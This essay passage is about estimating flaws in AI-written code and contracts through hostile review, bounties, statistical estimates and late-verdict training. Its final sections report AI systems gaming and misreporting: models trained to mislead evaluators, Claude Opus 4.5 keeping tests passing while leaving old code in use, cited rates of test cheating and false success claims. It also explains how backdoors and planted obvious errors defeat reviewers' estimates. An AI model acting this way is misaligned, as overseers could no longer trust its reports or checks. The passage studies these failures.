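Take a model-written program that handles refunds for an online shop. A review could go like this:

1. Describe the opponent. One is a customer who wants more money back than they paid, can spend a weekend and $500 on AI tools, and has read the public documentation but not the code. Another is a former employee who has read the code.
2. Search, with at least as much time and computing power as the opponent would have. Ask the reviewers for attacks, because models asked for an opinion tend to approve.
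3. Check each claim. Someone who did not find the flaw runs the attack on a private copy and sees whether the shop loses money.
4. Repair the cause, and keep the attack as a permanent test.
5. Search the whole program again, including the parts that the repair did not touch. Stop when a full-strength search finds nothing that would be worth the opponent's while.

The description of the opponent determines which findings matter. An attack that costs $10,000 and wins a $200 refund is no threat. But the opponent's assumed budget should allow for progress, because $500 will buy a much better search in three years. For a contract, the description should assume the opponent knows every email from the negotiations, and a simulated dispute has to replace the test run in the third step.

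*Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026) describes a similar process at HireNimbus, a company that builds software for small service firms. One AI agent writes the code, and another writes hostile tests from the same specification without seeing the code. When a test fails, the system classifies the failure as a bug, a gap in the specification, an ambiguity in the specification, or noise such as a broken test environment. The classification matters because rewriting the code wastes time if the specification allows two behaviours.

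One team's payments feature passed its tests after two rounds. The team later discovered that final invoices left out deposits customers had paid outside the payment system, and that discounts were missing from the final charge. The specification covered neither case, and the tester had worked from the same specification as the builder, so it had no reason to test them. At least one reviewer should therefore start from what the business needs, or what an opponent wants, and read the specification afterwards.

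A review system also has to distinguish a review that found no problems from one that failed. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) describe a system they built in which one company's model reviews the work of another company's model. An early version recorded a review as complete even if the reviewer had received only 1% of the text. They later found that it also accepted some reviews that had been cancelled and some in which the reviewing program had exited with an error. The system could have recorded any of these as a review that found no problems.

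### Repairs that open new flaws

A fix for a different bug introduced the Linux networking bug that lasted from 2006 to 2025. A fix changes something that other parts of the program may rely on, and its author is usually thinking about one attack.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often reviewers introduce errors. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and submitted either the original or a revised version.

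| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Reviewing a good draft can introduce errors, because most of what a reviewer might change is already correct. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs (12%) when reviewing them. Requiring reviewers to demonstrate a failure before anyone changes the code should prevent most of this damage, since no input makes a correct program fail.

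Reviewers can also notice a real failure and misdiagnose it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program from one benchmark, it described the symptom correctly 98% of the time but named the right type of bug only 59%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the risk is general. A repair based on the wrong diagnosis may stop the demonstrated attack but leave the cause in place.

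Adding words to fix one gap in a contract can narrow the text around them. Suppose the frozen-food company's drafter fixes the ransomware problem by adding "including because of a ransomware attack" after "unavailable". Later a faulty software update stops the loading system, and the warehouse argues that parties who wanted to cover every computer failure would have written that. The argument has some force because judges assume each added word has a purpose.

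### How much model critics find

Researchers have tested critics on several kinds of work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave Claude models that could run code 90 AI-written changes to Django. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) inserted 145 errors into research papers and showed them to two older models. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models, two of them also on an outside benchmark of 50 real code changes, for which people had listed the problems a reviewer should raise.

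| Study | Reviewer | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 30 of 55 wrong changes rejected (55%) | 2 of 35 correct changes rejected |
| Song | GPT-5.4 | 38% of planted errors per review | 71% of findings matched no planted error |
| Kumar and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, outside benchmark | 41% of listed problems | 67% of findings matched no listed problem |
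| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral | 12% of inserted errors | Not comparable |

The Opus result is the most relevant to current practice, and it shows why a pass from one model is modest evidence. If a sixth of incoming changes are wrong, about 9% of those that Opus accepts will still be wrong. Opus caught 18 wrong changes at low effort, 29 at medium and only 30 at high.

Opus may be better than this suggests. Shen and colleagues had a model check whether the original request required the behaviour that each stricter test looked for. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the model judged that it did not, so some of Opus's apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals. But the coding agents' mistakes were accidental, and a flaw that someone had deliberately hidden would probably be harder to catch.

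Asking for scrutiny also helps. In Alharbi's study, giving the models a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper raised detection from 12% to 22%. Both models also gave the papers much higher scores than human reviewers did, even the papers the conference had rejected.

Small planted bugs can make critics look better than they are. Kumar and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of flaws found with the share of findings that are right. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real changes. The real changes were about 20 times as long, so some decline is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates it because a script treated the lines altered in each real repair as the location of a bug, although repairs also include reformatting and tidying. On an outside benchmark with answers written by people, the same model scored 0.36.

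The false-alarm figures need similar care, because a reviewer who reports a real flaw that nobody planted gets marked wrong. *Pramana* (2026) examined supposedly correct programs that models had rejected, and found that some contained real defects that the tests had missed. Checking only the findings that a model labels serious is also unwise. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other companies labelled 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their incorrect ones major or critical.

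All four studies in the table tested models without human help, so they do not change CriticGPT's result about human-model teams. Anthropic's disclosures are closer to a team effort, since models did the searching and outside firms confirmed the great majority of the findings they reviewed.

### Whether a second reviewer is independent

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one missed, so companies often have one developer's model review another's work. In a small pilot by Xu and Chen, the second model raised at least one important point on 8 of 20 tasks (95% confidence interval 19% to 64%). The only judge of importance was another model, from the same family as one of the two models. The pilot also had no comparison group with a reviewer from the same company, so it cannot show that using a different company's model made any difference.

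Song made that comparison on texts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by that model found 64 of the 150 planted errors (43%), while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from adding a stronger reviewer than from adding a different one. The mixed pair still missed 65 errors, and its 57% comes from one of the more favourable combinations of runs. Other combinations found as few as 45%.

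Larger studies show that models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that models could come to share blind spots just as people defer to them more. The models tested are now old, and part of the overlap arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, reviewers that share a mistake would still miss the same flaw.

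*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. With programs from a single model, that share fell below 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than a calculation that assumes independent failures would suggest. Human programmers have the same problem. In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, separate teams wrote programs that failed on the same inputs.

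Correlated errors are a problem for panels that predict court rulings, and they also appear in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had reached their answers in different ways.

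Running the same reviewer again may add little. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed. A reviewer with a different method is probably a better addition than a fourth language model. For code, that could be a fuzzer, which tries inputs regardless of how likely they seem. For a bond contract, it could be a lawyer who has worked for creditors in a default.

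### Paying people to find flaws

Reviewers also need a reason to look hard for flaws and report them honestly. Many software projects run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for each reported flaw that the project accepts. A client can also rely on opposing lawyers to find flaws, or pay a red team for its time.

| Reviewer | Earns money by | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunter | Getting a report accepted | Sends doubtful reports in case one pays |
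| Opposing counsel | Protecting the other side | Keeps quiet about errors that help their own client |
| Paid red team | Working the agreed hours | Has little reason to keep going after a few good findings |

Opposing counsel may be more motivated than a red team or a bounty hunter, but a contract that has survived their review is safe mainly for the other side. A red team has less reason to invent problems than a bounty hunter, though it may go easy on a customer who wants good news before a launch.

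Bounties worked tolerably well while a convincing report took real effort. It is worth submitting a report if

*p* × *B* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the project accepts it, *B* is the bounty and *c* is the cost of writing it. With a $2,000 bounty and a 1% chance of acceptance, a report is worth $20. Few people would spend a day writing one for that, but many would let a model write it for $1. If the project's volunteers need two hours to check each report, they will spend about 200 hours for every real flaw.

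The curl maintainers ended their bug bounty in January 2026 because, according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'". The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had already tried other remedies, according to LWN, a Linux news site. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, though public shaming helped a little.

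Reports improved after the payments stopped. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem and that about 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly above the level before AI reports became common. Almost every report now involved AI. The models were improving at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the change came from removing the incentive. The workload didn't fall, because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years, and roughly five in six were still not vulnerabilities.

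Google had similar trouble in 2026. In March it complained about reports of invented and trivial bugs. By October invalid reports had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. That month Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

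Projects could keep paying for flaws if reporters paid a deposit and lost it when a report was invalid. With a $25 deposit, a report with a 1% chance of acceptance would lose about $6 on average, while one with a 15% chance would still earn about $278. The project would then make money by rejecting reports, so someone other than the maintainers should decide disputed cases. Requiring a working attack with every report is simpler, and for many kinds of flaw a computer can check the attack before a person reads the report. Contracts can't be tested this way, so a client who wants hostile lawyers to search a draft should probably pay them for their time and ask a different lawyer to judge what they find.

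## Estimating the flaws a review has missed

A reviewer who reports 12 flaws may have found nearly all the flaws in the work or only a tenth of them. The client needs to know the reviewer's recall, which is the share of real flaws found, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many exist. Testers can estimate it by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewer finds, by having the reviewer judge old work whose flaws have since come to light, or by comparing the findings of several reviewers who worked separately.

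### Planting known flaws

Suppose a tester adds 50 errors to a long contract without telling the reviewer. The reviewer finds 30 of them, or 60%, plus 12 errors that were already in the contract. If the original errors were as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewer also found about 60% of those. The contract therefore had about 20 original errors, and the reviewer missed about 8.

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to alter the wording of about 1,100 American commercial contracts, producing more than 7,500 flawed versions with about 24,000 planted errors. The errors are of ten kinds, because each of five faults (ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, bad structure and outright contradiction) has a version that conflicts with another part of the contract and a version that conflicts with the law. In one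 example, "agree to act in good faith" was changed to "agree to attempt to act in good faith", which is weaker than California law requires.

In the easiest test, a model only had to say whether a document contained any error. On one set of contracts, with ambiguities that broke the law, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 92% of the flawed versions, but the published rates imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the clean ones. Recall means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who objects to everything has perfect recall.

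A harder test required the models to point to each error. These are averages over the ten kinds of error, for the larger of the two contract collections:

| Model | Planted errors missed | Findings that matched no planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 80% |

When the error conflicted with a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably do much better. Some of the unmatched findings may be real faults in the original contracts. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the fewest unmatched findings, but it also wrote the planted errors, so it may have been good at spotting its own style.

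These errors probably don't resemble the ones that opponents exploit. Roy Choudhury and colleagues kept only strong, unambiguous contradictions. This gives the test clear answers, but it would have excluded the pari passu clause, which most of the market read as harmless. Planted errors are also recent changes to a finished text, so reviewers can sometimes find them because they clash with their surroundings, unlike a bad term that lawyers have copied for decades. Finally, the researchers tested each kind of error in isolation, but some real loopholes come from combining two provisions that are harmless separately.

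Planted errors can therefore make a reviewer look better than it is, as they did in Kumar and colleagues' test of critics. Testers can reduce the problem by planting flaws taken from real disputes and security fixes, or by having experts alter one step of a real scheme, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues did with 36 tax plans. A poor score on planted errors is easier to interpret than a good one, because a reviewer who misses half of the blatant contradictions is very unlikely to do better on subtle ones.

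### Replaying past cases

A replay tests a reviewer on real flaws, which avoids the question of whether the flaws are realistic. The tester picks a past date, gives the reviewer a text and only the information available then, and compares the reviewer's verdict with what people discovered later.

Qu tested a bug predictor called VulnBERT in roughly this way. VulnBERT estimates the risk that a change to the Linux kernel introduces a bug. It combines CodeBERT, a small language model for code released in 2020, with 51 hand-written features, such as whether the change takes a lock without releasing it. Qu trained it on data up to 2023 and tested it on data from 2024. VulnBERT flagged 92.2% of the changes that introduced bugs and 1.2% of the safe ones. CodeBERT without those features flagged 89.2% of the changes that introduced bugs and 48.1% of the safe ones.

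Qu also reports that 98.7% of VulnBERT's alarms were correct. That figure depends on the share of changes that were buggy. The published rates imply that about half were buggy in the test, but the share is probably much lower in ordinary work. If 5% of changes introduce a bug, VulnBERT would flag about 46 buggy changes and 11 safe ones in every 1,000, so about one alarm in five would be false.

A replay can mislead if the model already knows the outcome. A language model trained in 2026 has almost certainly read about Argentina's defeat in New York, so its warning about a pari passu clause from 1999 would not show that it could have predicted the ruling. Telling the model to ignore later events helps little, because it may be unable to separate what it worked out from what it remembers. It is safer to use flaws that people discovered after the model's training data ended. Qu's test does well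 on this point, since CodeBERT is older than the bugs from 2024. But Qu also gives an example in which VulnBERT assigns a 72% risk to the 2006 change that caused a 19-year-old networking bug. That change falls within the training period, so the example is much weaker evidence than the 2024 results.

The test is also misleading because it contains only flaws that someone has found. Qu collected the data in January 2026, so a bug introduced in 2024 appears only if someone found it within about two years. The data are therefore right-censored, and a change whose bug will go unfound for ten years counts as safe. Suppose a year's changes introduced 1,000 bugs and people have found 600 of them. If a model catches 92% of those 600 but only 40% of the other 400, the replay will give its recall as 92% when the true figure is 71%. Qu acknowledges that VulnBERT learned from bugs that people had found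 and may miss new patterns.

Undiscovered bugs also distort the false-alarm rate, in the opposite direction. If VulnBERT flags a change with a bug that nobody has noticed yet, the test counts a correct warning as a mistake. Testers could correct some of both errors by repeating the scoring every few years, as more bugs are found.

### Two reviewers and their overlap

The third method, *capture-recapture*, needs no planted flaws or old cases. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. *Crowdtesting* (2018) describes how software testers use the method to estimate the number of bugs.

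Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a program and another, working separately, finds 15. Five flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found 5 of the first reviewer's 20 flaws, or 25%. If the second reviewer also found 25% of all the flaws, and that came to 15, there must be 60:

estimated total = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m* = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the two lists, and *m* is the number of flaws on both. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With four shared flaws the estimated total would be 75, and with six it would be 50.

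If the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. *Crowdtesting* then adds the two lists together, which would mean that no bugs are left, even though a lack of overlap is a sign that many are.

The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first reviewer found it. This assumption is usually false, because both reviewers notice the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones. If the program has 120 flaws, two independent reviewers who found 20 and 15 would share 20 × 15 / 120 = 2.5 of them on average. If shared habits double the overlap to 5, the estimated total is still 60, which would leave 30 flaws unfound, but the actual number unfound is 90. In general, if shared blind spots make the overlap *c* times as large as chance would, the estimate is 1/*c* of the true total. Language models share many blind spots, so using two of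 them as reviewers will tend to give an estimate that is too low. If each reviewer reads a different half closely, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

More reviewers make it possible to allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. One simple formula, called Chao1, uses the number of flaws that turned up exactly once (*f₁*) and exactly twice (*f₂*):

estimated total = number found + *f₁*² / (2*f₂*).

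*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six rounds of testing find 12 different bugs, seven of them seen once and two seen twice. Chao1 estimates the total at 12 + 49/4, or about 24, and the paper's more elaborate formula also gives 24. Such methods need more data than a typical review provides, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. These methods also can't account for flaws that none of the reviewers is able to see, because those flaws don't affect the counts.

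### The chance that the next finding is new

Someone deciding whether to pay for more searching may only need to know how likely it is to find a new flaw, not how many flaws there are in total.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method for this from ecology. An ecologist who keeps catching new species of beetle knows that the forest contains more. Böhme treated each input from a fuzzer as a caught animal, and the path that the input took through the program as its species. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next input follows a new path is

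*f₁* / *n*,

where *f₁* is the number of paths that exactly one input has followed and *n* is the number of inputs so far. To see why this works, imagine removing one input at random. Its path would be missing from the records only if no other input had followed it, and the chance of picking such an input is *f₁*/*n*.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million, or one in 142,000, that the next input follows a new path. After 24 hours the estimate fell to about one in 1.3 million. As Böhme counts paths, an input that triggers an undiscovered crash must follow a new path, so these estimates are also upper limits on the chance that the next input reveals a crash. The fuzzer found no crashes in a week of running.

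Böhme's data also provide a check on Chao1. It estimates a total of about 6,400 paths from the 12-hour figures and about 5,200 from the 24-hour figures. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was nearly a fifth too high and the second slightly too low. Estimates this accurate are good enough for deciding whether to keep searching, but not for a precise claim about what is left.

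The same calculation works for contract reviews if someone records repeated findings. If 200 separate short reviews each produce one valid finding and 12 flaws appear only once, the next valid finding has about a 6% chance of being a new flaw.

Good–Turing assumes that every test is a random draw from the same source. Modern fuzzers break this assumption because they learn from earlier inputs and concentrate on promising ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimates then substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop after a small fraction of the testing needed. An AI reviewer that uses its earlier findings to decide where to look next would cause the same problem.

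The estimate can also be far too high. Some testers count the pieces of code that an input reaches, and one input can reach many new pieces at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input enters a new part of a program and raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece seen only once. There are 3, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this correction reduced the typical error by four-fifths.

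### When a search finds nothing

A review that finds no flaws still gives an upper limit on how often the output fails. If the output fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* random tests with no failures, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

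*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows the limits of estimating a failure rate from repeated attempts. The researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its timing. The model failed if it used an ordinary comparison such as `==`. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, so the rate was probably below 0.15%. A version trained to be safer also produced none, so the two results could not show whether the training had helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

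A failure rate below 0.15% may also be too high in practice. At that rate, a million uses would bring up to 1,500 failures.

### How an attacker defeats the estimates

The rule of three and Good–Turing require independent tests drawn at random from the cases that will matter later. Capture-recapture requires reviewers who find flaws independently of one another. Every method also requires someone who can recognize a flaw when a test reveals it. These conditions hold only roughly when the flaws are honest mistakes, and an opponent can deliberately break them.

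Suppose a programmer hides a back door that opens for one secret 64-bit number. A billion random tests all pass, so the testers conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in a billion. They are right, since the real rate is about 1 in 18 billion billion, but the programmer knows the number and gets in on the first attempt.

A dishonest drafter can also manipulate capture-recapture by adding obvious errors, which make the work look safer. In the earlier example, two reviewers found 20 and 15 flaws in a program, with 5 in common. Suppose its author adds ten errors before the review that both reviewers are sure to find. The lists grow to 30 and 25, and the overlap to 15, so the estimated total is 30 × 25 / 15 = 50. The reviewers have found 40 of these, so only 10 seem to remain instead of 30.

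Statistical estimates are most useful against accidental flaws. If the drafter might be hostile, a client learns more from a reviewer who searches where someone would hide a weakness, and from a proof where one is possible.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Developers face a related problem with the models themselves. They may test a few hundred requests before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst result in a large set of requests from a much smaller one:

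1. For each test request, measure the probability *p* that the model responds in the unwanted way. It may be tiny but is rarely zero.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. For many distributions, the extreme scores lie close to a straight line.
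4. Extend the line. The riskiest of 90,000 requests should have about the score that one request in 90,000 exceeds.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were much closer than that, so the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Even these misses were small in absolute terms, because most of the probabilities were very small. Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions.

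Measuring the probability of any harmful answer normally takes thousands of attempts per request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost by creating an unsafe version of the model, in which bad answers are common, and correcting for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give it, the original gives it 0.01% of the time. The full estimate averages this correction over *k* sampled answers:

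estimated risk = (1/*k*) Σ *h(xᵢ)* × *P*(original gives *xᵢ*) / *P*(unsafe version gives *xᵢ*).

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This *importance sampling* matched the results of direct counting, using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

Angell and colleagues also show that asking a model once reveals little about what a persistent opponent could get from it. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times. Rewording could matter even more. One request had about a 1 in 8 million chance of a harmful answer, while a paraphrase not designed as an attack had a 28% chance. The researchers could still forecast the worst risk in a larger set of requests, but they split a pool of paraphrases at random. Versions of the same request probably ended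 up on both sides of the split, which would make forecasting easier than with new requests.

Of these methods, the one Reichherzer and colleagues developed for their timing problem is the closest to judging AI-written code. They compare the model before and after safety training, then push it in the opposite direction from that training until insecure code becomes common. From about 1,000 attempts at that level, they estimate how often the code fails and how quickly the failure rate changes with the size of the push, then extrapolate back to the model without the push. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000.

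The large errors came on longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways. If the altered model seldom produces the kind of failure that the original does, the sample will not represent that kind. In one such case, the new method's estimate was about eight times too low, and the estimate from importance sampling on the same attempts was about 24 times too low. In another, the importance sampling estimate was more than 70 times too low, while the new method's was close. An auditor can't tell beforehand which kind of case they have. The study covers one small model and a few short tasks.

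*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without building an altered one, and keeps shifting effort to half-finished answers that look likely to turn out badly.

These methods can only estimate how often a known kind of failure occurs, because a program or a model has to recognize each failure. They work well for estimating how often a model writes a leaky comparison, but they can't estimate how often it writes a contract with a loophole that no lawyer has thought of. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, and noted that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model.

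### Estimates age with the searchers

Every figure in this section depends on who or what did the searching. Böhme notes that the fuzzing estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, capture-recapture with two language models estimates the flaws that such models could find, and a replay of past cases covers only what people have found so far. In 2026 an AI model found an OpenBSD bug that was 27 years old, and for most of that time none of these estimates would have included it.

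Developers can measure how large this error has been in the past. Suppose two models from 2025 found 30 flaws in a set of programs, and the overlap between their findings implied that 30 more remained. If a model from 2026 then finds 90 more, the number remaining was at least three times the estimate, and a cautious developer would multiply today's estimates by a similar factor. But that factor reflects one year of progress in searching, and a long-term contract or a widely used program may have to withstand ten or twenty years of it.

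## Training models when the verdict comes late

A client can use hostile review and estimates of missed flaws to judge a single output. A developer would prefer a model that produces fewer flaws, but has to train it long before any court or attacker gives a verdict. When work is hard to check, the reward usually comes from a person or another model that approves or rejects the output when it is produced.

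### Reward for looking sound

Suppose reviewers notice a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time and reject the output when they do. Approval of these outputs rises by 30 percentage points whether the model learns to avoid the flaw or to disguise it so that nobody notices. Training rewards both equally, and disguise may be easier to learn.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions and write programs. The reward only approximated correctness, and the models learned to persuade evaluators even when the work was wrong. The researchers then rewarded a model only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question task, the reward gave no credit for good explanations, so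 the model's explanations were unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure". The accurate reward removed most of the incentive to mislead, but it did not produce work that people could easily judge.

In a more recent example, from an essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach". Greenblatt also noticed that reviewing models judged a project less well when the system doing the work had already been using similar reviews to decide what to do next. Optimizing the work against one reviewer seemed to make it harder for another to assess.

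*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own measurements of similar behaviour. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks exaggerate the problem because cheating is the only way to pass. Both companies have also released newer models.

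### What later outcomes could teach

Much of this work becomes easier to check with time. Six months after a strategy memo is written, some of its predictions have come true, and after a year, code has either kept working or failed. Laboratories already receive complaints and follow-up questions weeks after a model has given advice, and a model could ask the user to report back in six weeks. This is a good argument for collecting outcomes more systematically, especially for software, where a repair can often be traced to the change that made it necessary. But some work, including much legal drafting, has no clear outcome even after years.

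Suppose a model drafts 10,000 contracts. If 1% lead to a dispute within five years and a tenth of those disputes reach a public ruling, the developer gets ten labels. Counting the other 9,990 contracts as successes would repeat the mistake of treating a year without disputes as proof that a contract is sound. The ten rulings are also a poor sample of the disputes, because the easy cases settle before a court rules on them.

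Assigning credit is also hard. If a 60-clause contract loses in court because of one clause, a single bad score for the whole text also penalizes the 59 harmless ones. A written judgment helps because it identifies the clause, which most rewards don't do. But the fault may lie in how two clauses interact, or outside the text, as when the judge in Argentina's case relied partly on the country's conduct.

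By the time a ruling on a contract arrives, the developer will have replaced the model that wrote it. The developer can still train a newer model on the old contract and its outcome. But the newer model may make different mistakes, and the old ruling provides no information about those.

Models can game late rewards too. Greenblatt warns that models trained on long-run outcomes might learn long-lasting tampering that influences how people later judge the work. For example, a drafting model could discourage clients from reporting problems.

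### A bound on the cost of delay

Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of this problem. In each of *T* rounds, a learner chooses one of *K* options and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, but learns the size of that loss only *d* rounds later. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the single option that would have been best throughout. In 2016 Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that a suitable learner can keep its expected regret below about

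√((*K* + *d*) × *T* × ln *K*),

leaving out a constant factor.

Suppose a company chooses among 10 drafting styles and produces 1,000 contracts a week for 100 weeks, so *K* is 10 and *T* is 100,000. If it learns each loss immediately, the formula gives a regret bound of about 1,500, or 0.015 per contract. A delay of one week makes *d* equal to 1,000 and raises the bound to about 15,000, or 0.15 per contract. A delay of one year raises it to about 109,000, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 100,000 here.

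Real drafting also breaks the assumptions behind the bound:

- Every loss eventually arrives. Most contracts never get a verdict.
- Each loss belongs to one known choice. A lawsuit may turn on any clause, or on several.
- The learner has a short, fixed list of options. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of texts.
- Nobody changes the losses in response to the learner. The theorem allows an adversary to set them in advance, but real opponents will study whichever style becomes common.

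Regret is also a sum over all rounds, so a learner with low regret can still produce one disastrous contract. Developers therefore need a measure they can compute during training as a substitute for the verdict.

### Predicting the verdict

One substitute for a late verdict is a *reward model*, a program trained to predict how a later judge would score an output. The developer trains it on old texts whose outcomes are known, then rewards the drafting model for outputs with high predicted scores. This provides a score within seconds, even for a contract that will never reach a court.

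Training steers the drafting model toward drafts that the predictor scores highly, including ones that don't deserve it. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of drafts, but the other 1% contain a reassuring phrase that earns them a perfect score whatever else they say. A single draft has a 1% chance of containing the phrase. If the model writes 100 drafts and training reinforces the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft contains the phrase and wins. Training then makes the phrase more common. The predictor's 99% accuracy was measured on old texts, which no longer resemble what the model writes.

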